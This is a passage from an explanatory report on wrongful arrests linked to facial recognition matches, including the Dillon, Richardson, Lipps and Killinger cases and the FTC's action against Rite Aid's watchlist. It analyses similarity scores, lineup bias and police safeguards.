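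The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) shows that the nine searches concerned murders, robberies and aggravated assaults, and that only one produced a lead. In 2020, 60 per cent of 115 searches had produced a possible match. All nine probe images in 2025 showed Black men. The department reported no breaches of its policy that year, and its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists none for the first weeks of 2026. But these are the department's own reports, and they would not include a breach that nobody noticed.

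No wrongful arrest from a face match in Detroit has come to light since Woodruff's, but police have run so few searches since then that this is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Hers was the only known wrongful arrest from the 100 searches in 2023. If each search still had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a wrongful arrest, there would be about a 69 per cent chance that the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 led to none. The most direct benefit so far may be that police run fewer face searches.

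The audit could reveal more about the earlier years. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it was complete, but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings. Detroit's settlement does not bind other Michigan forces, which can still request searches from the state police.

Police argue that face searches give them leads in serious cases that might otherwise stall. BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit's controversial use of facial recognition* lists leads in 20 robberies and 12 murders. David Martin, a Wayne State University professor involved in a federal crime-reduction project in the city, called the department's use "judicious", noting that the number of searches equalled only about 1 per cent of the number of violent crimes that year. The Michigan State Police say that a ban would put the public at greater risk and force examiners to compare images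 by hand, which is slow and costly.

The argument is plausible, but a lead does not always solve a crime. The Detroit department says it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or a conviction. Without those figures, nobody can tell how many offenders the searches caught, or how many have escaped since the searches became rare.

### The known cases in the United States

The failures in Detroit also occurred elsewhere. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law* cites a January 2025 Washington Post investigation of 23 police departments. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified through facial recognition without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this went against official policy.

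*Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) summarises the Post's detailed examination of eight wrongful arrests. Police did not check the suspect's alibi in six cases and failed to collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three cases and evidence that contradicted the match in two. Some officers called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". One of the eight, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after a detective searched with a blurry image of a hooded man in a surgical mask.

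When Woodruff sued in 2023, the ACLU knew of six people, all Black, who had reported being falsely accused based on a face match. In spring 2026 Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, listed 14 wrongful arrests, and some of the people arrested were white.

| Arrest | Person | Where the case arose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey |
| July 2019 | Michael Oliver | Detroit |
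| January 2020 | Robert Williams | Detroit |
| June 2021 | Kimberlee Williams | Maryland |
| August 2021 | Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis, Missouri |
| March 2022 | Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland |
| November 2022 | Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana |
| February 2023 | Porcha Woodruff | Detroit |
| September 2023 | Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada |
| August 2024 | Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida |
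| October 2024 | Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix, Arizona |
| April 2025 | Trevis Williams | New York City |
| July 2025 | Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota |
| August 2025 | Beau Burgess | Orlando, Florida |

By June 2026 the ACLU's count had reached at least 15, compared with the Federation of American Scientists' nine, so the total depends partly on who compiles it.

The true number is probably higher, because police rarely disclose that they used a face search and most states do not require them to. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to reach the list. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but spent six months in jail over bank frauds there. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a mailing list, and a recipient ran the search. The bank told police in two of the three counties involved only that someone had "recognized" her.

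The count also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many face searches American police make. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be a rate of one in 1,000 if police had made 15,000 searches, but one in a million if they had made 15 million. The count cannot show whether face searches lead to more wrongful arrests than older methods do either, because that would require comparable figures for arrests that began with a mistaken witness or a bad tip.

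## Jacksonville Beach and Fargo: two investigations that stopped at the match

Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps, both on the ACLU's list, each went to jail after one police agency ran a face search and another acted on the result. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, Florida, more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. Lipps lived in Tennessee, and police wanted her for bank frauds in North Dakota. Both say they had never been to the town where the crime took place.

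### Robert Dillon and the "93 per cent match"

Dillon sued in June 2026. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) and an amended version that the ACLU filed in July set out his case. They quote police notes and reports, but much of what follows is allegation.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer watched the security video and took two photographs of the computer screen with his phone. They were low-resolution, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that police used these photographs for the face search, although they could have exported a frame from the video. According to US forensic guidance, the software typically works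 better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and 64 is enough only in ideal conditions.

A week later, Officer Scott O'Connell of the Jacksonville Beach police took over the case. The restaurant's manager told him that the man was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times. O'Connell looked through booking photographs and the local sex offender register without finding a suspect, then sent pictures to neighbouring agencies. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied on 15 December, and O'Connell's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

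A similarity score is not a probability, and one candidate's score means little without the others. According to the complaint, Walters did not tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned, how they had scored, that the image was poor, or that the result was only a lead. The lawyers found no sign that O'Connell asked about any of this.

O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was "convinced it was you". Dillon told him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, O'Connell answered, "I'm convinced it's you." If so, he discounted evidence against the match as soon as he heard it, which is typical of automation bias. However, his own comparison of the two faces may have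 swayed him as much as the score did. The complaint alleges that he never checked the video for the scar and kept no record of the call.

### The lineup and the licence plates

On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was "100%" sure.

Dillon's lawyers argue that she did not witness the crime. She had told O'Connell that she was busy and did not see or hear all of the man's exchange with the girl. But she had described a "weird feeling" about the way he dealt with her, so she probably saw some of it. She also said she knew him from earlier visits. She was a better witness than the security consultant in Detroit, who had seen the thief only on video.

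O'Connell had also asked for a search of data from licence plate readers, cameras that record the plates of passing vehicles. Two days after the lineup, an analyst reported that the readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach, on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. That is weak evidence of innocence, because a driver can take a route without cameras or borrow a car. But O'Connell's only other check that did not depend on Dillon's face, a search of local police records for earlier contact with him, had also found nothing.

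The manager's description was a stronger reason for doubt. If the man she described was a regular customer, he was probably not the man in the photograph, who lived 300 miles away.

Police had other ways to find the culprit. He had collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or through an app, using an account tied to a phone number, email address or payment card. The complaint alleges that police never requested those account records, looked through older video for clearer pictures of the regular customer, or showed any photographs to the girl.

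### What the judge did not see

The investigation was then inactive for six months. On 31 July 2024 O'Connell requested a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. In the application he cited the 93 per cent match and wrote that the manager had picked out "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology".

According to the complaint, he left out the plate search, the manager's remark about a regular customer, the distance to Dillon's home, Dillon's denial, the scar and the poor quality of the probe image. He described the lineup as "sequential", although the manager had also seen all six photographs side by side. He wrote that the manager's description of the suspect was similar to the victim's, but did not give the victim's description or say that the manager had been busy during the incident.

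If these allegations are correct, the judge saw two pieces of evidence that agreed and nothing that contradicted them. Dillon's lawyers argue that a full application would not have shown probable cause. A court considered the same kind of argument in a case from Florence, Kentucky.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024, in front of his wife. He spent the night in custody, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest, when his lawyer showed Dillon had been at work on the day of the crime, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). By then he, a commercial crabber, had lost about a month's work in the most profitable part of the stone crab season. Clearing the arrest from his record took almost a year. No police agency had apologised by the time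 he sued, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

### Why a lookalike spoils a lineup

In a photo lineup, police place the suspect's photograph among several "fillers", photographs of people they know to be innocent. With five fillers, a witness who guesses will choose a filler five times out of six, and police will know that the witness is unreliable. This protects an innocent suspect only if the suspect resembles the culprit no more closely than the fillers do.

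A face search removes that protection. The software picked Dillon from a large database because he looked like the man in the probe image. Police normally choose fillers who look like the suspect, so these fillers would have resembled the culprit only through their resemblance to Dillon. Of the six, Dillon therefore probably looked the most like the culprit, and a witness with a good memory of the culprit could easily choose him.

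In the invented figures used earlier, a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time and a close lookalike 30 per cent of the time, so a pick only doubles the odds of guilt. If the witness could not tell the lookalike from the culprit, a pick would not change the odds. A pick is stronger evidence in an ordinary lineup, where an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the five fillers do. If the witness still picks somebody 60 per cent of the time when the culprit is absent, that suspect will be picked 10 per cent of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by six.

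The ACLU argues that such a choice "merely repeats" the match. That goes slightly too far, because a witness who met the culprit may remember something the camera missed, such as the colour of his eyes, and reject the lookalike. If the manager had rejected Dillon, that would have been good evidence in his favour, but her choosing him added little evidence against him. Her certainty does not change that, because a witness can feel she recognises a man who only closely resembles the culprit.

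A filler in a lineup must be someone police know is innocent. Other people on the candidate list also resemble the culprit, but they can't serve as fillers because one of them might be the culprit. A better safeguard is to find other evidence before holding a lineup, as Detroit now requires. In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests known to the ACLU in June 2026, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a lineup.

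### Florida's FACES system

The original complaint states that Walters searched FACES, the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, across the state, has run it since 2001, according to Common Dreams. FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022 and handled over 8,000 searches a month. It now holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos, uses Idemia algorithms and is open to 221 local, state and federal agencies, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

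In the amended complaint, Dillon's lawyers no longer name the system that produced the 93 per cent score, and they have dropped the Pinellas sheriff from the suit. They say only that Walters used a facial recognition database and that his office has access to FACES, so it is uncertain whether FACES returned Dillon as a match.

The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy on FACES that described results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination". But it did not explain what such a determination involved, set a standard for images or require a supervisor to review a warrant application. The ACLU argues that an officer could take a lineup to be the agency's own determination, and that O'Connell did so. The policy also gave no guidance on results from any other system.

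The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had faced questions about its handling of matches before. In 2015 its detectives arrested Willie Lynch over a $50 crack cocaine deal after a FACES search using a poor photograph. The software gave the match a low score, but an analyst told the officers that Lynch was probably the culprit. She later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives conceded that they never received the other candidates' photographs. Lynch maintained that the match was false. Whether or not he was right, the case showed nearly a decade before Dillon's arrest that an analyst could pass a match to detectives without important information about it.

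### What the sheriffs and prosecutors replied

The Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment, except to say that the State Attorney's Office alone decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, told a local television station in 2025 how he would respond to an officer who treated a face match as probable cause: "I would probably kick you out of my office." After Dillon sued, the sheriff's office told Action News Jax that it could not comment on pending litigation (*Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*).

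The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office replied that results from its system "are never 'matches'" and that police must establish probable cause independently. It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to arrest someone "solely" because his photo appeared in the results.

O'Connell, however, relied on the manager's choice from the lineup as well as the search. Both sheriffs condemned arrests based on a match alone, but police can easily satisfy a rule against that with a lineup that adds almost no evidence. Waters did say that there had "better be a lot more" than the match, and his own office's next known case tested that standard.

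### Jalil Richardson and two mistaken witnesses

Atlanta Black Star reported that a man paid $30,000 for a car in a Jacksonville supermarket car park in April 2025, then learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. The seller had shown him a fake Georgia identity card. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search on security video from the car park, and the search returned Jalil Richardson, who lived almost 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Officers described Richardson as an "85% match", according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

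Richardson learned of the warrant in March 2026, when he called the police to his home about something else and they arrested him. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after his lawyer produced time cards showing he was at work in Charlotte when the seller met the buyer. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

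The sheriff's office defended the investigation in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. It said the buyer and his brother, who had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, had each picked Richardson from a lineup, and that it was incorrect to assume the face search was the deciding factor. The State Attorney's Office said the 85 per cent match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, and a judge had agreed.

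The brothers were good witnesses by ordinary standards. If the suspect looked no more like the seller than the fillers did, two independent choices would be strong evidence. On the invented figures above, they would multiply the odds of guilt by 36, turning the earlier example's odds of 21 to 1 against into odds slightly in favour. If the suspect closely resembled the seller, both brothers could pick him by mistake for that reason, and their choices would multiply the odds by only four, leaving them at about 5 to 1 against.

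The face search was also the reason police showed them Richardson's photograph. The sheriff's office said there was "other information" behind the warrant but did not describe it. A phone call to Richardson's employer would have been a much better test than a second lineup.

The office also described the score as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", but the score measures similarity, not probability. The same confusion makes an "85% match" sound convincing.

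### An arrest from stolen photographs

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, September 2026) describes another arrest by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. The man, whom the reporters call Nick, was a 38-year-old father of two who worked as an assistant manager in a supermarket. The case cost him $45,000.

An undercover officer had been exchanging messages on the dating app Skout with a man who believed he was talking to a 13-year-old girl. The man, a known sex offender, sent two photographs copied from Nick's Facebook page. Police ran them through FACES, which returned Nick as a candidate, and arrested him on that basis alone, according to Biometric Update. After Nick posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them a baby.

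In this case the software seems to have been right. The probe image and the stored photograph it returned both showed Nick. The mistake was to infer that the man pictured was also the sender. Even a perfect algorithm would have led police to Nick, and a careful reviewer would have confirmed the match. A lineup would not have helped either, since nobody had met the sender. Police needed evidence of who controlled the account, such as login records or the phone that sent the messages.

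Whenever a suspect supplied the probe image, even a correct match may likewise identify someone who did not commit the act. A photograph on a fake identity card or social media profile may show the person who used it or somebody else, whereas security video at least shows someone who was there.

The lead officer declined to discuss the case. Prosecutors did not add her to their Brady List, a roster of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. Their spokesman told Webster-Bass (2026, *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*) that officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or an arrest, not for mistakes. Webster-Bass agrees that the officer was not dishonest. This policy is reasonable for a list about truthfulness, but defence lawyers will not learn from the list that an officer has relied too heavily on a face match.

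### Angela Lipps and the two Fargo police departments

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. On 14 July US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee for the frauds, while she was looking after four children, according to WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026).

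Early reports attributed the face search to the police in Fargo, but their chief, Dave Zibolski, said at a press conference on 24 March 2026 that Fargo has no facial recognition software of its own and uses state and federal databases. MPR News (2026) reported that police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran the suspects' fake identity cards through their own software.

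That software was Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs, many scraped from the internet, according to A&E (2026). The Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department* records that the department paid Clearview $1,000 for face recognition in 2020, which supports the chief's account. The reports conflict, but most likely West Fargo ran the search and Fargo relied on it to arrest Lipps.

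Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports that a Fargo detective then compared the security video with Lipps's social media accounts and her Tennessee driving licence photo. The detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*.

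This comparison had some value because the search had used the photograph on a fake card, and somebody needed to check that the woman in the bank also looked like Lipps. But it did not place Lipps in North Dakota or corroborate the match. If the search had returned a lookalike, her facial features would match too, and many women share a body type and a hairstyle.

No one from the Fargo police contacted Lipps before her arrest. Her lawyer, Jay Greenwood, later found bank records showing that she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, according to Gall (2026), in *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error*. Prosecutors dismissed the charges on 23 December, and Lipps was released the next day, The Jerusalem Post reported. She had been in custody for 163 days. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so prosecutors can charge her again.

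Fargo's detectives could also have checked the lead with North Dakota's state intelligence centre. They did not send it the security images at first, and when they later did, analysts there returned other possible suspects, according to the news aggregator Particle News' *Fargo Police Tighten Facial Recognition Use After Wrongful Jailing From AI Match*. A second search could have produced more lookalikes, but if the two results had differed, detectives would have had reason not to rely on the first.

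The Fargo police initially said they had used the right safeguards. A week later Zibolski admitted that the department had made mistakes and announced changes to its policy. MPR News called this an apology, but a few days later Reason ran a headline saying that police had refused to apologise to Lipps. Particle News' *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman’s Wrongful Jailing* reports that Zibolski still maintained there had been probable cause, noting that a prosecutor had reviewed the case and a judge had approved the extradition.

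Reports also differ on whether Lipps has sued. Gall wrote in March 2026 that the case had led to a civil lawsuit. But Ballweber reported in *Attorney outlines potential lawsuit plans after AI led to Fargo Police’s arrest* that Lipps had hired lawyers to pursue civil rights claims and had not yet filed. In *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error*, O'Neal also described a suit as planned.

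### How responsibility was spread

| Person | Who ran the search | Who sought the arrest | Other support for identity | What pointed to innocence | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Jacksonville Beach police | One witness's lineup choice | Evidence that he was at work | Overnight |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | The same office | Two witnesses' lineup choices | Time cards | 86 days |
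| "Nick" | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | The same office | None reported | Another man had sent his photographs | Until he posted bail |
| Angela Lipps | West Fargo police | Fargo police | A detective's comparison by eye | Bank records | 163 days |

Walters could see the candidate list and the scores, while O'Connell had Dillon's denial, his address and a plate search that found nothing, which was enough to doubt the match. A fuller report from Walters would have helped, but it might not have been enough, since Detroit's detectives received a clear written warning with their match and arrested Robert Williams anyway. If the complaint is accurate, O'Connell bears the most responsibility, because he knew of evidence against the match and kept it from the judge. Walters is responsible for passing on a misleading number without a warning, and both agencies are responsible for having rules that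 let this happen.

According to published accounts, the Fargo detective failed to look for evidence that would have cleared Lipps, whereas O'Connell allegedly found such evidence and left it out. How much blame West Fargo deserves depends on how its officers described the result. Zibolski said they had identified "a potential suspect with similar features", which is a fair description of a candidate and gave Fargo no reason to skip its own investigation.

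Police in both places pointed out that prosecutors or judges had approved their requests. That approval is a weak defence when the officials who gave it saw only what the police showed them. Prosecutors in Jacksonville deserve more criticism over Richardson, because they knew the case rested on a face match and two lineups and still considered that enough after the charges against Dillon had collapsed.

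Time in jail had little to do with the quality of the match. Dillon posted bond the next day, but Lipps and Richardson were arrested in other states and waited for extradition. Lipps spent 108 days in custody before she reached the jail in Fargo's county on 30 October. Fargo police say nobody told them she was in custody until 5 December, and prosecutors dropped the charges 18 days later. Her bank records had been available all along, but the jails holding her were not investigating the fraud. The detectives who had sought her arrest were, by their own account, not tracking whether anyone had found her.

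## Reno and Rite Aid: matches made by private businesses

Detectives in Jacksonville Beach and Fargo sought the arrests of Dillon and Lipps without ever meeting them. In Reno, Nevada, a police officer met the suspect in person and was holding the man's valid driving licence, but still arrested him after a facial recognition match from a casino.

Casinos and shops use live facial recognition to compare customers with private watchlists of people they want to exclude or watch. The business decides who goes on the list, and no court reviews the choice. The man the Reno casino was looking for was on its list because he had fallen asleep there.

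### Jason Killinger at the Peppermill

*Complaint*, by Killinger's lawyer (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), quotes extensively from the officer's body camera footage. The quotations are good evidence of what the officer said, but the complaint's account of his motives is one side's argument.

Killinger, a lorry driver for UPS, was a regular at the Peppermill casino. Late on 16 September 2023 he gave a dealer his Peppermill player's card, which had his name on it, and played craps for a few hours. At about 3 a.m. a guard greeted him as "Mike" and asked for identification. The guard read his licence, apologised and left. Moments later other guards surrounded Killinger and handcuffed him. The casino's software had matched him with a man the complaint calls M.E., whom the Peppermill had barred that March.

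The first guard had checked the alert against an identity document and accepted the document, but his colleagues overrode him. They could also have looked up Killinger's player's card, since he estimates that he had gambled there hundreds of times.

Officer Richard Jager of the Reno police arrived before dawn, and the guards told him that the software had found a 100 per cent match. Killinger's licence was a Real ID, which Nevada issues only to people who apply in person with proof of identity and address. He also had a debit card and the player's card in his pocket. His vehicle registration, insurance card, pay slip, medical card and union card were in his car outside. Killinger offered to show the pay slip, but Jager replied that only fingerprints would settle the matter.

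Jager also had a copy of M.E.'s licence. It described a man five years older and 50 pounds lighter than Killinger, with hazel eyes instead of blue and a different address and signature. Only Killinger's licence allowed its holder to drive lorries with double and triple trailers. Jager compared the two licences at Killinger's request and confirmed this difference, but did not change his mind.

### How a valid licence became evidence of fraud

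Jager first suspected that one of the two licences was fake, so he asked for a records check. It showed that both were valid and that neither man had ever been arrested. The simplest explanation was that two different men looked alike, but Jager told his supervisor that Killinger probably had "a hookup with the DMV", the state's licensing department, and had obtained two genuine licences in different names. The supervisor thought they should arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints.

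After accepting the match, Jager took any document in Killinger's name to be part of a deception. A crude forgery would have suggested that Killinger was lying, while a genuine licence suggested that he was lying with corrupt help. Better proof of identity therefore made him look like a more skilful fraudster. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that even a small difference in height became a reason to doubt his licence.

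Evidence supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. The casino's security director testified that about 10 per cent of alerts were false, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. On that figure, the odds after an alert are 9 to 1 that the customer is the barred man. Nearly every innocent customer with a licence has a genuine one in his own name. Suppose, very generously to Jager, that one barred man in 100 has a second genuine licence in a false name. The odds become:

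9 × 1/100 = 0.09

That puts the probability that the customer was the barred man at about 8 per cent, or odds of about 11 to 1 against. The match had seemed likely, but the records check should have made it unlikely.

Jager also relied on his own eyes. He told Killinger that the software had reached the same conclusion as "my feeble human brain". But his opinion did not corroborate the match, because the software had picked out Killinger for the same resemblance.

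The officer was not certain, however. He told a jail employee that he "genuinely kinda" believed Killinger, and he told Killinger that police had caught murder suspects with similar systems. He seems to have treated the arrest as a way to find out who was right. Fingerprints did settle the question, but an officer needs probable cause before making an arrest. Letting Killinger go home would have done little harm, since he was suspected only of returning to a casino that had banned a man for sleeping.

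### Eleven hours, and the prosecution that followed

The jail released Killinger at about 4.10 that afternoon. The complaint puts his time in custody at 11 hours, counting from Jager's arrival. It was about 13 hours counting from when the guards handcuffed him. This Is Reno (2026) gives about four hours, which is roughly how long the complaint says he spent in handcuffs. A doctor who examined him the next day found bruised wrists and strained shoulders.

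Fingerprints confirmed Killinger's identity while he was still in jail, but the city then prosecuted him for trespass under his own name. Jager's report stated that he had presented "conflicting identification", but Killinger had given one name throughout, and the other licence was the casino's copy of M.E.'s. A prosecutor who read only the report would have thought the police had caught a man using two identities. As in Dillon's case, the officer's paperwork left out the best evidence of innocence.

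The case was still open in November 2023, when a prosecutor refused to drop it permanently because the police fraud unit was investigating. Biometric Update reports that the city attorney's side could not confirm that Killinger was the barred man and asked Detective Monique Sheahan to investigate. She watched body camera footage of M.E. receiving his trespass notice and saw that he and Killinger were different people. She also found no evidence of a plot at the licensing department. Court records show that she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. The city eventually dropped the charge.

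### One officer's mistake or the city's practice

Killinger sued Jager in July 2025 and later brought claims against the city. He settled with the casino on undisclosed terms, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest for Crime*. Under federal civil rights law, a city is not automatically liable for an officer's error, so to win against the city he has to show that its own policy, practice or lack of training caused the violation of his rights.

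On 22 January 2026 Jager testified that a match needed corroboration and that he had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. This Is Reno reported that he also apologised and said he had received no training on facial recognition. The lack of training counts against the city, and the lack of corroboration counts against Jager if he knew in 2023 that he needed it, though he may have learned this since.

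The suit alleges that Reno officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches, but that number is unproven. Conneller (2026) reported in *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others Flagged* that Killinger asked in August 2026 for the names of 168 other people whom the Peppermill's software had allegedly identified. Many of them may have been on the casino's list. But an arrest without probable cause is unlawful even if the match is correct, so the names could help establish a practice of unlawful arrests as well as find other victims.

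A former Peppermill guard has since disputed the security director's figure of 10 per cent, saying in a sworn declaration that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were false. He said that up to a dozen false alerts a day had scores of 100 per cent, some for people who looked nothing like the person on the list. He also described minimal training and constant pressure to make arrests. His figure is an estimate from memory, and the director has an interest in giving a low one. But even if only 10 per cent of alerts were false, police who arrested everyone the software flagged would arrest one innocent person for every nine people who were on the list.

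The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, filed a brief supporting Killinger in September. They argue that the city is liable because it did not teach officers that a similarity score is not a probability of identity. The city's lawyers have defended the software as reliable. That defence would be weak even if the software were excellent, because Jager had in front of him a valid licence in another name, which the software had never processed.

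In October 2026 Killinger's lawyers asked the judge, Miranda Du, to rule without a jury trial that the city is liable for the wrongful arrest. A policing expert they hired argues that the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been M.E.

### How Rite Aid built its watchlist

The Reno suit concerns one man, while the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how a private watchlist worked across hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. The commission (FTC, 2023), a consumer protection agency, drew on the company's own records in its complaint. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, CBS News reported, and settled without admitting or denying them.

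Rite Aid and two vendors built a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest", mostly people the company suspected of crimes in its stores. Managers trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the company generally kept the photographs indefinitely.

Many of the photographs were poor. Staff took them from security cameras and mobile phones, and sometimes photographed a picture on a video monitor. Rite Aid's rules required even lighting, a neutral expression and a face turned towards the camera, but staff regularly ignored these rules. An executive complained to a vendor that a single photograph uploaded that day had already caused "dozens of false alerts". The entry for that photograph included an instruction to contact the police.

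Rite Aid did not ask either vendor for test results. The first vendor disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification in its contract, and the second labelled each result a "PROBABLE match" in its alerts and advised discretion. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

### What staff did with an alert

When the software found a match, it sent both photographs to employees' phones with an instruction. For most entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. If Rite Aid considered the person potentially violent, it told staff to call 911. For other entries, the instruction was only to watch the person and offer customer service.

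Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct, but they generally could not see the similarity score, and nobody had taught them how to compare faces. Company policy called for one to two hours of training, mostly on how to use the software, and in nearly all cases Rite Aid had no record that an employee had received it. Staff were also meant to call out the name on the entry before asking someone to leave, but by July 2020 most entries had no name.

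Staff often went further than their instructions. Between December 2019 and July 2020, when the instruction was to observe a customer, they more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing them.

### Alerts from the other side of the country

Employees recorded thousands of false matches in those months, even though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. One photograph produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores in five days. Another, from a store in the Bronx in New York, produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, nearly all in or around Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of that second photograph's alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

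Sharing photographs between distant stores made such errors much more likely. Suppose that 1,000 people a day enter a store, the watchlist has 20,000 photographs and the false match rate is one in 10 million (all invented figures). The store can then expect two false alerts a day:

1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 2

With a watchlist of 200 people from nearby stores, a store would expect one false match every 50 days. A shoplifter from the Bronx is unlikely to visit a pharmacy in Los Angeles, so a local list would lose few correct matches. The calculation assumes that every photograph is equally likely to cause a false match, but the Bronx case shows that one bad photograph can cause far more than its share. Rite Aid could have removed that photograph after its first few false matches.

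Rite Aid also placed the cameras unevenly. About 80 per cent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas, so a store in those areas was about six times as likely to have it. Low-scoring alerts, which were more often false, were also more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and for entries with typically female names.

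In one case the software matched a Black woman with a photograph of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. A glance at the two pictures should have been enough to reject the match. In another store, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

### What the order required

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. The company also had to delete the photographs and any algorithms derived from them, and tell other businesses that had received them to do the same.

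Before Rite Aid uses facial recognition again after the ban, or any other automated biometric system to watch customers, it must test the system in realistic conditions. The order gives checking government identity documents as an example of how to verify a match. Jager had such a document, a licence, but he used the match to judge whether to trust it.

Rite Aid must also train operators every year, including on automation bias and on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It must record whether each match was right and what staff did in response. Every month it must remove photographs linked to two or more wrong results, a rule that would have removed the Bronx photograph early. It must stop using a system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate.

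The company must normally notify people when it puts them on a watchlist and when it acts against them because of a match. It can withhold notice for safety reasons. It must investigate complaints and acknowledge each one within seven days.

These rules are demanding, but they apply to only one company. They came more than three years after staff recorded the thousands of false matches, and they included no compensation for the customers.

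### Shop staff, police and the person flagged

Businesses argue that they need to protect their stock and staff. Rite Aid said it wanted to keep people it considered likely offenders out of its stores. No guard can remember tens of thousands of faces, and a warning that a violent person has returned could prevent an assault. The FTC maintained that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh the harm. Properly weighing the benefits against the harm would require figures on the thefts and assaults that alerts prevented, and Rite Aid did not even track how many of its alerts were correct.

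The argument is strongest for alerts that prompt staff to be watchful or keep their distance, because a mistake then does the customer little harm. It is much weaker for ejecting or searching somebody. Calling 911 about a supposedly violent customer is the hardest case, since waiting may endanger staff but a false alarm sends police to confront an innocent person they believe is dangerous.

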